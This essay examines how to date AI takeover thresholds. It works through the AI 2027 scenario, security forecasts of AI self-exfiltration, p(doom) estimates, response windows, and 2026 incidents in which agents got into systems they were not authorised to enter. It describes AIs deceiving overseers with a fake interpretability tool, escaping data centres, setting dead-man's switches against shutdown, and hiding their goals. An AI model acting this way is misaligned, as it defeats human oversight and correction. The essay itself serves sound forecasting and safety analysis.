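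The date of the catastrophe also depends on the definition. On Ord's definition, humanity loses its potential when it can no longer escape a bad future, so the catastrophe is complete by about the start of 2028, when the economy is booming and most people are optimistic. In the story, robots scan the victims' brains for study or possible revival, and according to a note, arguably only a few people actually died. But the scans remain in storage under the AIs' control, so humanity has lost its future whether or not the scanned people count as survivors.

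### Why the window closes in December

By the end of December 2027, there is no longer anyone with the authority to shut Agent-5 down who wants to do so. No battle takes place that month, and nobody destroys an off switch. In August, officials and the company had agreed to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres in case anyone detected suspicious activity.

Much of this is misplaced trust. The committee has already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. Agent-5 understands what evidence would alarm its overseers and makes sure they never see any. It has built a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

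Politics and dependence also make it hard to pause or give up Agent-5. China is only a few months behind, so any pause looks like it would help China. Officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to competitors who use it. Those who do use it would soon find losing access as disabling as having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend. In 2028 Agent-5 manages the loss of jobs so skilfully that people are happy for it to replace them.

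Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose not to give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

December is therefore as much a political deadline as a technical one. Suppose that in February 2028, before Agent-5 had a large role in the armed forces or millions of robots, the President changed his mind and ordered the data centres to shut down. Nothing in the story implies that the order would certainly fail, so the President's own point of no return could come somewhat later in 2028. December is a better date for outsiders, who would have to persuade him while competing with an adviser he trusts more.

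*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the deadline slightly earlier. The reviewer thinks humans have basically lost once Agent-5 can influence the people who control it, which happens in November in the story. In the timeline the reviewer considers most likely, humans lose control mostly in 2028, because they can't coordinate well enough to stop AI even before it is superintelligent.

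The reviewer also expects Agent-4 to be less patient. Having read *AI 2027*, it would know that a committee might shut it down, so it would probably escape from its data centre and set up dead-man's switches that would trigger retaliation if its makers turned it off. In that version, force or the threat of it would help end the period in which people could stop the AI, and the AI could deter a shutdown long before it had an army of robots.

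### Would defenders still have options?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the last part of the story. In *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025), he accepts for the sake of argument that superhuman AI will arrive, but questions whether the AIs could kill everyone so easily.

Buterin thinks an AI is quite unlikely to annihilate humanity cleanly with a bioweapon. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters against disease. People might also wear devices that make and inject treatments on the spot. He wants individuals to have AIs that run on their own machines and are loyal to them. He concedes that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but thinks defenders could gain a lot even without winning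 cleanly.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo admitted that real events would probably be messier than the story. He also agreed that a rival company with an aligned AI could prepare for any particular attack, including a bioweapon. His main objection was that the race ending contains no aligned AI. Nobody in it has worked out how to make AIs loyal to anyone, and the two strongest AIs have joined forces. People would have to order their sensors and medicines from the AIs planning to kill them, which could supply defective ones.

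Tom Davidson, another participant, thought such sabotage would be risky for the AI. Employees could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had left out an excellent idea that the experts included, the employees would have evidence of misalignment and could train against it. Kokotajlo doubted that they would agree on what the evidence meant, because an AI with bad intentions can look much like one with reasonable but different priorities. He accepted that the situation would differ if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences, but in his story the leaders trust it.

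They also disagreed about how far behind a loyal AI could be. Kokotajlo thought a six-month gap would probably be too large, and that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson replied that six months matters little if an AI needs years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. If he is right, the delay between December 2027 and late 2029 would give a second company time to catch up, unless the leading AI first used its political influence to shut that company down.

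Another commenter suggested that a misaligned AI might side with humans against its rivals in return for, say, 80% of the resources in the reachable universe. Others doubted that humans could credibly make such an offer, or enforce the deal once the AI no longer needed them.

Buterin's case for stronger defences gives some reason to doubt that the AIs' victory in 2030 would be as certain as the story makes it, and so to place their secure advantage later. It moves the point of no return only if people could get those defences from an AI they had good reason to trust. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, suggested one way this might happen. If humans discovered in 2028 how to check whether an AI is aligned, they could find out that the AIs they were using were not, so those AIs would have to prevent the discovery. He thought superintelligent AIs could probably manage that, but that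 the need to do it might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat smarter than people. A little hope might therefore remain after December 2027, even in a world much like the one in the story.

### A countdown to 9 October 2027

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the supplements to *AI 2027*, uses "loss of control" for something much narrower than the end of human influence. It estimates how likely an AI would be to succeed if it tried to take over its own servers, and distinguishes three achievements. In partial subversion, the AI controls enough computing power to run unmonitored work, and people can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely. In full subversion, it also controls the power switches of an entire cluster, so people would have to intervene physically. In self-exfiltration, it copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it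 to stay.

Dean gives these probabilities of success for OpenBrain's best AI:

| | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | 1% | 4% | 30% |

The estimates rest partly on a poll of ten participants in a security forecasting session in January 2025. They judged how much hacking skill an AI would need to take over its servers or escape from a well-protected data centre. They gave their answers as a "hacking horizon", the time a top five-person team would need for hacking jobs that the AI completes half the time. The answers for both came to roughly a year, or 3,000 hours. In Dean's projection, OpenBrain's AI reaches that level around October 2027.

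A campaign website turned this into a clock. DitchAI's *The clock is running* counts down to 9 October 2027 and labels that date the "point of no return". DitchAI took Dean's figures for the hacking horizon, 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 in December, and assumed exponential growth in between. The horizon then reaches 3,000 hours after a fraction

ln(3,000/400) / ln(200,000/400) ≈ 0.32

of the interval, or about 40 days out of 122. Counting from 31 August gives 9 October. Counting from 1 August would give 9 September, and Dean's figures specify only the month, so the clock is more precise than its source.

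The clock dates the moment when an AI would be good enough at hacking to have a fair chance of taking over some of its own servers or copying itself elsewhere. It doesn't establish that the AI would try. In the scenario, Agent-5 still hasn't compromised the data centre in November, because the risk of being caught showing people faked computer code is too great. Under Dean's definition of partial subversion, people can also still turn the computers off. Humanity's point of no return in the scenario comes nearly twelve weeks after 9 October, and the AIs can't be sure of winning a fight until more than two years after that date.

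DitchAI's explanation of the point of no return doesn't match the number either. It lists three conditions: AIs that can act without approval, models that nobody truly understands, and the lack of any international agreement able to pause training. An AI's hacking horizon doesn't help predict when governments might sign such an agreement.

The site also gives a range, from February 2027 to late 2030, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower. To get those dates, DitchAI has to keep January 2027 as the starting point and scale only the time after it, so the range leaves out any delay in reaching January 2027's level of AI.

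The clock could still match a point of no return. If an AI escaped early and made itself dangerous to switch off, as MIRI's reviewer expects, people might lose the ability to correct it when it broke out of its servers. Anyone using the clock that way would need to argue for this, since Dean's figures don't cover what happens after an escape.

### When the three moments fall close together

In other stories, much less time passes between the thresholds. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) begins in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. The company that makes them uses repeated self-improvement to train a far more powerful successor, called U3. U3 automates the company's research and hides its real goals by acting cooperative. Some people worry about its alignment and about thoughts they can't interpret, but the company ignores most of these concerns because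 of competition. Once U3 is superintelligent, it secretly gains control of the company's infrastructure.

Clymer's whole story takes about two years, less than the time between the point of no return and the deaths in *AI 2027*. U3 is already superintelligent when its makers lose control of their own systems, so they lose the means to correct it at about the time it becomes able to win. A reader who confused the thresholds in this story would get the timing wrong by months rather than years, but those months might be all the time people have to respond.

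The two stories can't show which pattern is more likely, because the writers chose the events. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the point of no return could come years before AIs rule anything, and *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, describes a way for that to happen, so it would be circular to cite the story as independent evidence that he was right. He and his co-authors compare predicting superhuman AI in 2027 to predicting a third world war in that year, and say they are not particularly attached to this version of events. Their scenario is useful because a critic can pick out a step, as Buterin did with the bioweapons, and ask what would happen if it failed.

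The calendar dates deserve even less confidence. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They have continued to revise their timelines in 2026. MIRI's reviewer explains that the most likely year can come before the median because a story in which everything runs smoothly may be likelier than any other single story, but wars, scandals and new laws can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. In *AI 2027*, which tells such a smooth story, humans lose control at the end of 2027. The reviewer thinks a median story would probably put this around 2030 or 2031.

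A different pace would also change the gaps between the thresholds. If events after the October vote moved at a fifth of the speed, people would have about a year, instead of under three months, to reverse the decision before the point of no return. The order could change too. Agent-5 captures the government before it has robots because AI research speeds up much faster than factory building. If robots already ran most factories and armies while AIs were still poor at politics, an AI might have the power to win by force while people were still alert enough to stop it from trying.

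## Finding out which moment a forecast dates

*AI 2027* describes enough events for a reader to place all three thresholds, but most forecasts are a single year or percentage. To interpret one, a reader can use the exact wording of the forecaster's question to decide which threshold it matches. The reader then has to estimate the time between that threshold and the one that matters for their decision.

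The "automated coder" is a milestone that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tries to date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The company doesn't have to lay anyone off. This is a capability milestone, because the AI could reach it while being perfectly aligned, easy to switch off and very bad at politics.

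In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028. To date the point of no return from this, we have to add the lag between the two. In *AI 2027*, AIs go from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year, and people lose their last plausible chance in December. With the same lag, the point of no return would come by about mid-2029, but that lag comes from only one story. Someone who accepts the 2028 date could still put the point of no return in the 2040s if they expect a shortage of computing power to hold back AI research, or expect no point of no return at all if they think alignment will succeed.

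### Forecasts without a definition

Some predictions have no official wording to look up. In November 2026 Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects some of the replies. One person asked whether "no longer in control" meant something concrete, such as AIs preventing people from shutting them down. An OpenAI employee found the phrase confusing because some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment.

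Mowshowitz lists six moments that people might be timing, from the development of an AI with particular abilities, through the point of no return and a visible takeover, to everyone's death. He defines the point of no return as the time when human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome, and he thinks it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass it during 2027. This definition places the threshold very late, because it covers all of humanity and leaves almost no chance of success.

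Lifland's warning is also closest to a point of no return, as is computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 remark about the time left to act. Such statements are more useful for planning than a date for automated coding, but they usually leave out who would act and how.

### What current forecasts date

The AI Futures Project has since shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AIs will be able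 to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check all of this, because Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress again.

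Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. If Naam is right, the milestones will come later. That would usually delay the point of no return too, though the length of the delay depends on which abilities are lagging.

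Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, has a question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The median answer was July 2032 in August 2025 and October 2032 in July 2026. To qualify, a system must pass several tests, including assembling a model car from written instructions and holding a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. An AI that was very good at hacking and persuasion but could not assemble the car would not qualify, so the point of no return could come before this milestone.

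Anthony (2020) posted an easier question on Metaculus, about "weakly general" AI. In July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028. A headline about Metaculus's forecast for general AI could refer to either question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question onto a prediction market, but shows an expected year, 2036, rather than a median. An expected year is an average, so a small chance of a very late date pulls it later than the median.

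The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* counts an AI as artificial general intelligence only if it beats the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree such an AI exists before 2100. The panel's median year of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the forecasts imply an overall chance by 2050 of half of 80%, or about 40%.

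AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, the median forecast for when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the median was 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, although the two questions seem to describe almost the same event. AI Impacts published another round in September 2026, and anyone quoting a year from it should check which question respondents were answering. Both questions are also about what machines could do if people built them, so neither forecast covers how quickly anyone would put them in charge of anything.

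Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, forecasts a takeover directly and sees a high risk of one within three years. In a takeover, as he describes it, AIs pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The AIs must have gained and used an advantage by then, so humanity's point of no return comes at that moment or earlier.

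| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or chance | Nearest threshold | Lag to the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A company would give up its human software engineers before its AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | Capability milestone | Depends on how fast AI coders lead to AIs that can outmanoeuvre people |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would give up its human researchers before its AI | Probably 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | Capability milestone | Could be short if the AI is misaligned and designs its own successors |
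| Metaculus, July 2026 | One publicly known system passes every test | October 2032 | Capability milestone | Could be negative |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Capability milestone | Could be negative, as experts may be slow to agree |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | Capability milestone | Depends on how quickly people adopt them |
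| Christiano, November 2026 | AIs call the shots and nobody can stop them | High risk within three years | AI takeover | Zero or negative |
| Lifland, November 2026 | Humanity no longer controls its future | Possibly within 3 to 12 months | Point of no return, or takeover | None, if he means the point of no return |

Most of these forecasts date capability milestones, so a gap of decades between two rows may reflect different wording as much as disagreement about AI. But forecasters sometimes disagree about the same event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil about an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50% and Erdil about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but that is a different event, so it isn't comparable to Kokotajlo's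 estimate.

### Will the economy boom first?

Some forecasters prefer a milestone based on a quantity that statisticians already measure, such as world output. Christiano has suggested calling the arrival of powerful AI slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy normally grows by about 3%.

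In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that economic growth is only loosely connected to the point of no return. Better AI would cause both, but different abilities might cause each, and those abilities might take different lengths of time to have their effects. Anyone who expects growth and the point of no return to arrive together has to explain why the abilities and the delays should match.

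Kokotajlo describes several ways in which it could be too late before economic growth picks up. AI might master politics or war before it can do the many jobs that make up an economy. It might also be too expensive to replace ordinary workers. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could never replace the staff of a call centre, but it could direct a political faction. Even when AI is cheap enough, companies need years to design products and build factories, and a military or political takeover might be quicker. In a cold war, governments might keep their best AI out of the market altogether. Causing a catastrophe may also be easier than speeding up the world economy. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of actors could already cause a catastrophe, but none could speed up the world economy.

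An AI might not need to seize power at this stage. Kokotajlo thinks neutralising the people who would oppose it could be enough. Suppose an AI is misaligned because its makers used a faulty safety method. It has to convince officials that the method worked, but many respected people will probably be telling them so already. The AI only has to support those people, which is much easier than transforming the economy.

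Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. He thinks that by then it was fairly clear who would dominate the world, and that other societies could do little to change it. Yet world output was still following roughly the same trend as in antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth did not accelerate much until about 1850, so someone who had waited for faster growth as the signal would have been about 150 years late.

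The precedent shows that conquerors don't need an economic boom first. But most of those colonies later became independent, so 1700 was not a point of no return for self-government, though it may have been one for European dominance in the following centuries. AI also differs from ships and guns because it could do much of the economy's work directly. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy and takes seriously an objection Christiano made to it.

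Christiano read the argument and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought AI would speed up product development so much that companies could use each generation of AI to accelerate the economy in the months or years before a much better one appeared. The order also depends on which ways of changing course the definition of the point of no return includes. If it includes those that require enormous political will, people could still change course very late, when the economy would probably already be booming.

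Christiano's warning in 2026 that AIs might take over within a year leaves little time for economic growth to speed up first, though he could still think it will in most cases. A sudden boom would be a good reason for alarm whether or not he was right that growth speeds up before a takeover, but ordinary growth is reassuring only if he was.

### Converting one date into another

Because nobody knows the lag exactly, converting a forecast means combining two sets of probabilities. Consider a forecaster who assumes that AI development is heading for a takeover and wants to know when. The forecaster thinks a capability milestone will come in 2028, in 2030, in 2034 or after 2040, and gives each a 25% chance. The point of no return is equally likely to fall one year before the milestone, one year after it or three years after it, and the catastrophe follows three years after the point of no return.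 (All these numbers are invented.)

Four milestone dates and three lags make twelve equally likely combinations. The point of no return comes by the end of 2030 in three of them. It falls in 2027 or 2029 if the milestone comes in 2028, and in 2029 if the milestone comes in 2030. The catastrophe comes by the end of 2030 in only one, where the point of no return is in 2027.

| | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2034 |
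|---|---|---|
| Capability milestone | 50% | 75% |
| Point of no return | 25% | 58% |
| Catastrophe | 8% | 42% |

The same beliefs therefore support a 50%, 25% or 8% chance "by 2030", depending on which moment the forecast dates. A journalist who took the 50% for the chance of a catastrophe by then would overstate it sixfold, and someone who took the 8% for the chance that it will be too late to act would understate it threefold.

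Adding the average lag to the milestone's median date can give the wrong median date for the point of no return. The milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and the average lag is one year, so adding them gives a median of 2031. But the chance that the point of no return has passed by the end of 2031 is 42%, and it doesn't go above 50% until 2033.

Most forecasters don't take a takeover for granted. If this one thinks AI development has a 20% chance of leading to a takeover, regardless of when the milestone comes, the chance of passing the point of no return by 2030 falls from 25% to 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe by then falls from 8% to a little under 2%. The chance of reaching the milestone stays at 50%. A takeover might be more likely if the milestone comes early, because people would have had less time to prepare, and both figures for 2030 would then be higher.

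### Probabilities have endpoints too

People often summarise their view of AI risk as a "p(doom)", a single probability that AI leads to disaster. Two older estimates show how much this number depends on the endpoint the forecaster chooses.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith broke the risk into six premises. He estimated how likely each was by 2070 if the ones before it were true, and multiplied the estimates.

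| Premise | Chance if the earlier ones are true | Chance that all are true so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI agents that plan and understand the world, at an affordable price | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% | 14% |
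| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader could cite this table for either a 14% risk of a very costly failure or a 5% risk of existential catastrophe. The last two rows are close only because Carlsmith was 95% sure that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. A reader who agreed with his other estimates but thought there was an even chance of living well under AI rule would get 2.7% in the last row. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

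Christiano published separate figures for several outcomes in April 2023, in a post called *My views on "doom"*:

- 22% that AIs take over. In 15 of these 22 percentage points, the AIs that humans build take over themselves. In the other seven, those AIs don't take over but build smarter AIs that later do.
- 20% that most people die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This consists of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war.
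- 46% that within the same ten years humanity irreversibly makes its future worse. This includes the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes and 15% for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia.

His p(doom) in 2023 could therefore have been 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. By these figures, a takeover would kill most people only about half the time. He warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise, since he might give different ones on another day.

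His recent statements are harder to turn into one figure. He says in his 2026 lectures that developing AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because developers will probably take more care, but still considers it exceptionally high. He again treats deaths separately, saying that many people would be reasonably likely to die during a takeover or soon after, and that even if they survived, it would end human self-determination. Comparing the coin flip with his 22% doesn't show how much his views have changed, because the 22% did not assume the fastest possible development.

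In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. Dividing the first figure by the second wouldn't give the probability that superintelligence leads to takeover, because only the second assumes no slowdown.

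The press then made his answer sound more exact. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, leaves out his comparison with 1%. On a logarithmic scale, any figure above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%.

To compare two people's p(doom), a reader needs to know which outcome each one means, by what date, and on what assumptions. Carlsmith's 5% allows for a 48% chance that by 2070 people either can't build the dangerous systems or have little reason to. If people can build them and have strong reason to, his estimate rises to about 10%, which removes part of the apparent gap with Christiano.

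How forecasters define the outcome can make an even bigger difference. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviewed Prakash Narayanan, who puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" but gives a 5% chance that by then every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one. Many people would call that doom. Averaging his zero with a 5% from someone who does would mix estimates of two different outcomes, so the result wouldn't be a forecast of either.

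### Can anyone check a forecast of the point of no return?

A forecast that humanity will pass its point of no return in 2029 seems impossible to score, because nothing visible has to happen that year. If people are thriving in 2040, the forecaster can say that humanity got lucky, and if a takeover has killed everyone, nobody will be left to check the forecast.

A deeper difficulty is that dating a point of no return requires forecasting what effect people's actions would have if they tried to intervene. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts, such as whether a party will win an election, from conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if it wins. Even a conditional forecast may not show what the party's victory would cause. For example, if governments ordered AI shutdowns only after alarming accidents, shutdowns and disasters would tend to occur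 together even if shutdowns prevented many disasters.

Forecasts of takeover have a related problem, because a year without a takeover is only weak evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose someone thinks Christiano's 10% for the coming year and a sceptic's 1% are equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a takeover, the probability that the 10% was right should fall only from 50% to about 48%, since both forecasts made that outcome likely. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence is easier to test. If someone again starts with even odds between his figure and a sceptic's 1%, a year without superintelligence should lower the probability that his was right to about 40%.

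To deal with this difficulty, Kokotajlo suggests looking for better signs, such as whether smaller failures have given people a warning, whether many different groups are developing AI, and how seriously the public takes the risk. He thinks it is better to work hard to make the right concept precise than to settle for one that is easy to measure but misses what matters. People who disagree can choose such signs in advance and each write down what they predict.

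*AI 2027*'s team has done this for capabilities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. Different ways of combining the predictions gave results from 58% to 84%, and by July 2026 newer data had moved their estimate to about 75%. So even measurable predictions can be disputed unless people agree on the scoring method as well as the questions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does similar work on a vaguer forecast. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, rewrites the prediction so that events could prove it false, and describes the intermediate progress it would require.

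For a point of no return, the signs should concern people's ability to act. If the plan is for governments to inspect data centres, two forecasters could each give a probability that by the end of 2028 inspectors will have the legal right to enter every large data centre in the United States and China, and that a test shutdown will have succeeded within a day. A common scoring rule, in which lower scores are better, squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% would score 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't.

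This would test whether the forecasters understand the politics and engineering of inspections. They might agree about every sign and still disagree about whether inspections could stop a misaligned AI, and scoring their forecasts would not settle that. They can at least show where they disagree by stating beforehand how much each sign would change their estimate. If one says that the plan's chance of success drops from 60% to 20% without legal access, and the other says it drops to 50%, they disagree about how much the plan depends on legal access.

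Events can also count directly against a claim that it is too late. Suppose a forecaster says that after 2029 governments will have less than a 5% chance of stopping a takeover by closing data centres. If governments close data centres in 2031, and investigators find that this stopped AIs that were about to seize control, an outcome the forecaster considered very unlikely has happened. The same outcome would be much weaker evidence against a forecast that had put the chance at just under 50%.

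## Estimating the time left to respond

Someone who has settled on a date for the point of no return still has to estimate how much of the time before then people could use to respond. People may notice the danger late, and they will then need time to agree on what to do. The phrase "response window" can make this estimate harder because people use it for three different intervals.

### Three intervals

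The first interval, the response window defined at the start, runs from the first usable warning to the point of no return. By definition, people can still act during it, though it may be very short. If the warning comes after the point of no return, there is no window, as in the exercise with an asteroid six months from impact.

A warning is usable only once it reaches someone who can act on it, so after the same event, some groups have less time to respond than others. If engineers see an AI copying itself to outside servers and a government hears about it three months later, the government has three months less to respond than the engineers do.

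The second interval runs from the moment an AI becomes able to win until it tries. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson suggests that if AIs are misaligned, this interval might end with a jump in their effect on the world, when they first realise together that they can disempower humanity and try to do so. Until then, people could still retrain the AIs or strengthen the world's defences, but this could provoke an attempt, and people might not know that the interval had begun.

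In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a similar condition, which they call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, advanced AIs already have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They think society will probably reach this state and would then have to maintain "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, limits on what AIs can do, and emergency plans. On this view, the second interval could last indefinitely, but only if people kept working to prolong it.

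The third interval runs from the attempt to the completed catastrophe. People can use it to keep control only if the attempt might still fail, for example because the AI expected its developers to replace it and so acted too early. Otherwise the interval can be long but of little help. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people live for about two and a half years after their last plausible chance of keeping control. People could still use such years for a lesser aim with a later deadline, such as helping some people survive.

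### A month-by-month example

An invented example shows how the first interval gets used up. An AI gives the first clear sign of misalignment in month 0, becomes unstoppable in month 10 and causes an existential catastrophe in month 36. A government could stop it by closing data centres, but this would take four months and have to be finished by month 10. The government must therefore start by month 6, its point of no return, which gives it a response window of six months.

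If officials take one month to detect the problem and three to decide what to do, they can start responding in month 4, with two months to spare. If the decision takes six months, they can't start until month 7, which is one month too late, even though the catastrophe is still 29 months away.

A shutdown that engineers have prepared in advance might take only two weeks. That would move the deadline to month 9.5, and even the slow government would meet it.

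| | Ready to start | Last moment to start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month decision, four-month response | Month 4 | Month 6 | Two months to spare |
| Six-month decision, four-month response | Month 7 | Month 6 | One month late |
| Three-month decision, two-week shutdown | Month 4 | Month 9.5 | Five and a half months to spare |
| Six-month decision, two-week shutdown | Month 7 | Month 9.5 | Two and a half months to spare |

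In general, if U is the time when the AI becomes unstoppable, and D, G and E are the times needed for detection, decision and execution, then

time to spare = U − E − (D + G).

The formula does not include the date of the catastrophe, so moving that date from month 36 to month 60 would not give the government any more time to respond.

Officials can easily subtract the execution time twice. The point of no return is the last moment to *start*, so month 6 already allows for the four months that the response will take. An official who subtracts those four months again will think the government has to start by month 2, and by month 4 will have given up with two months left. The opposite mistake is to treat month 10 as the last moment to start. Anyone who gives a deadline should specify whether the response has to begin or finish by then.

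Average delays can also mislead. If the decision is equally likely to take two months or eight, the average is five months. Adding one month for detection, a five-month decision would let the government start exactly on time, but in half of all cases the government would start three months late.

The example also assumes that both responses stop working in month 10. In month 8, an AI with growing political influence might make it impossible to order a shutdown, long before it could physically resist one. A planner therefore has to estimate U separately for each response.

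### How long detection took in 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide real figures for some of these delays. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face still didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July.

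The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI found suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. By then, seven days had passed since the attack ended and nine since it began.

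A full account took even longer. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and on 30 July was correcting its account of other parties' involvement.

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems without knowing whose they were. But if the agents had kept spreading, only OpenAI could have stopped them at the source, and it first had to discover that they were its own. Detection time can therefore depend on the response, because different responses need different information.

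The other incident happened earlier but took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. As Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports, that was 84 days later. (In Australia it was already 19 June when the agent got in, so the elapsed time was closer to 83 days.)

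Documents that the government later released to parliament show how long each stage of the delay lasted. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, about 55 days after it happened. Another 29 days passed before the company emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

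According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained the 29 days by saying it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Delays like these could decide the outcome in the month-by-month example. A government that learned of the danger after 84 days and took three months to decide could start its four-month response about a week before the deadline. If the news took nine more days to reach the decision-maker, the response would start about two days late.

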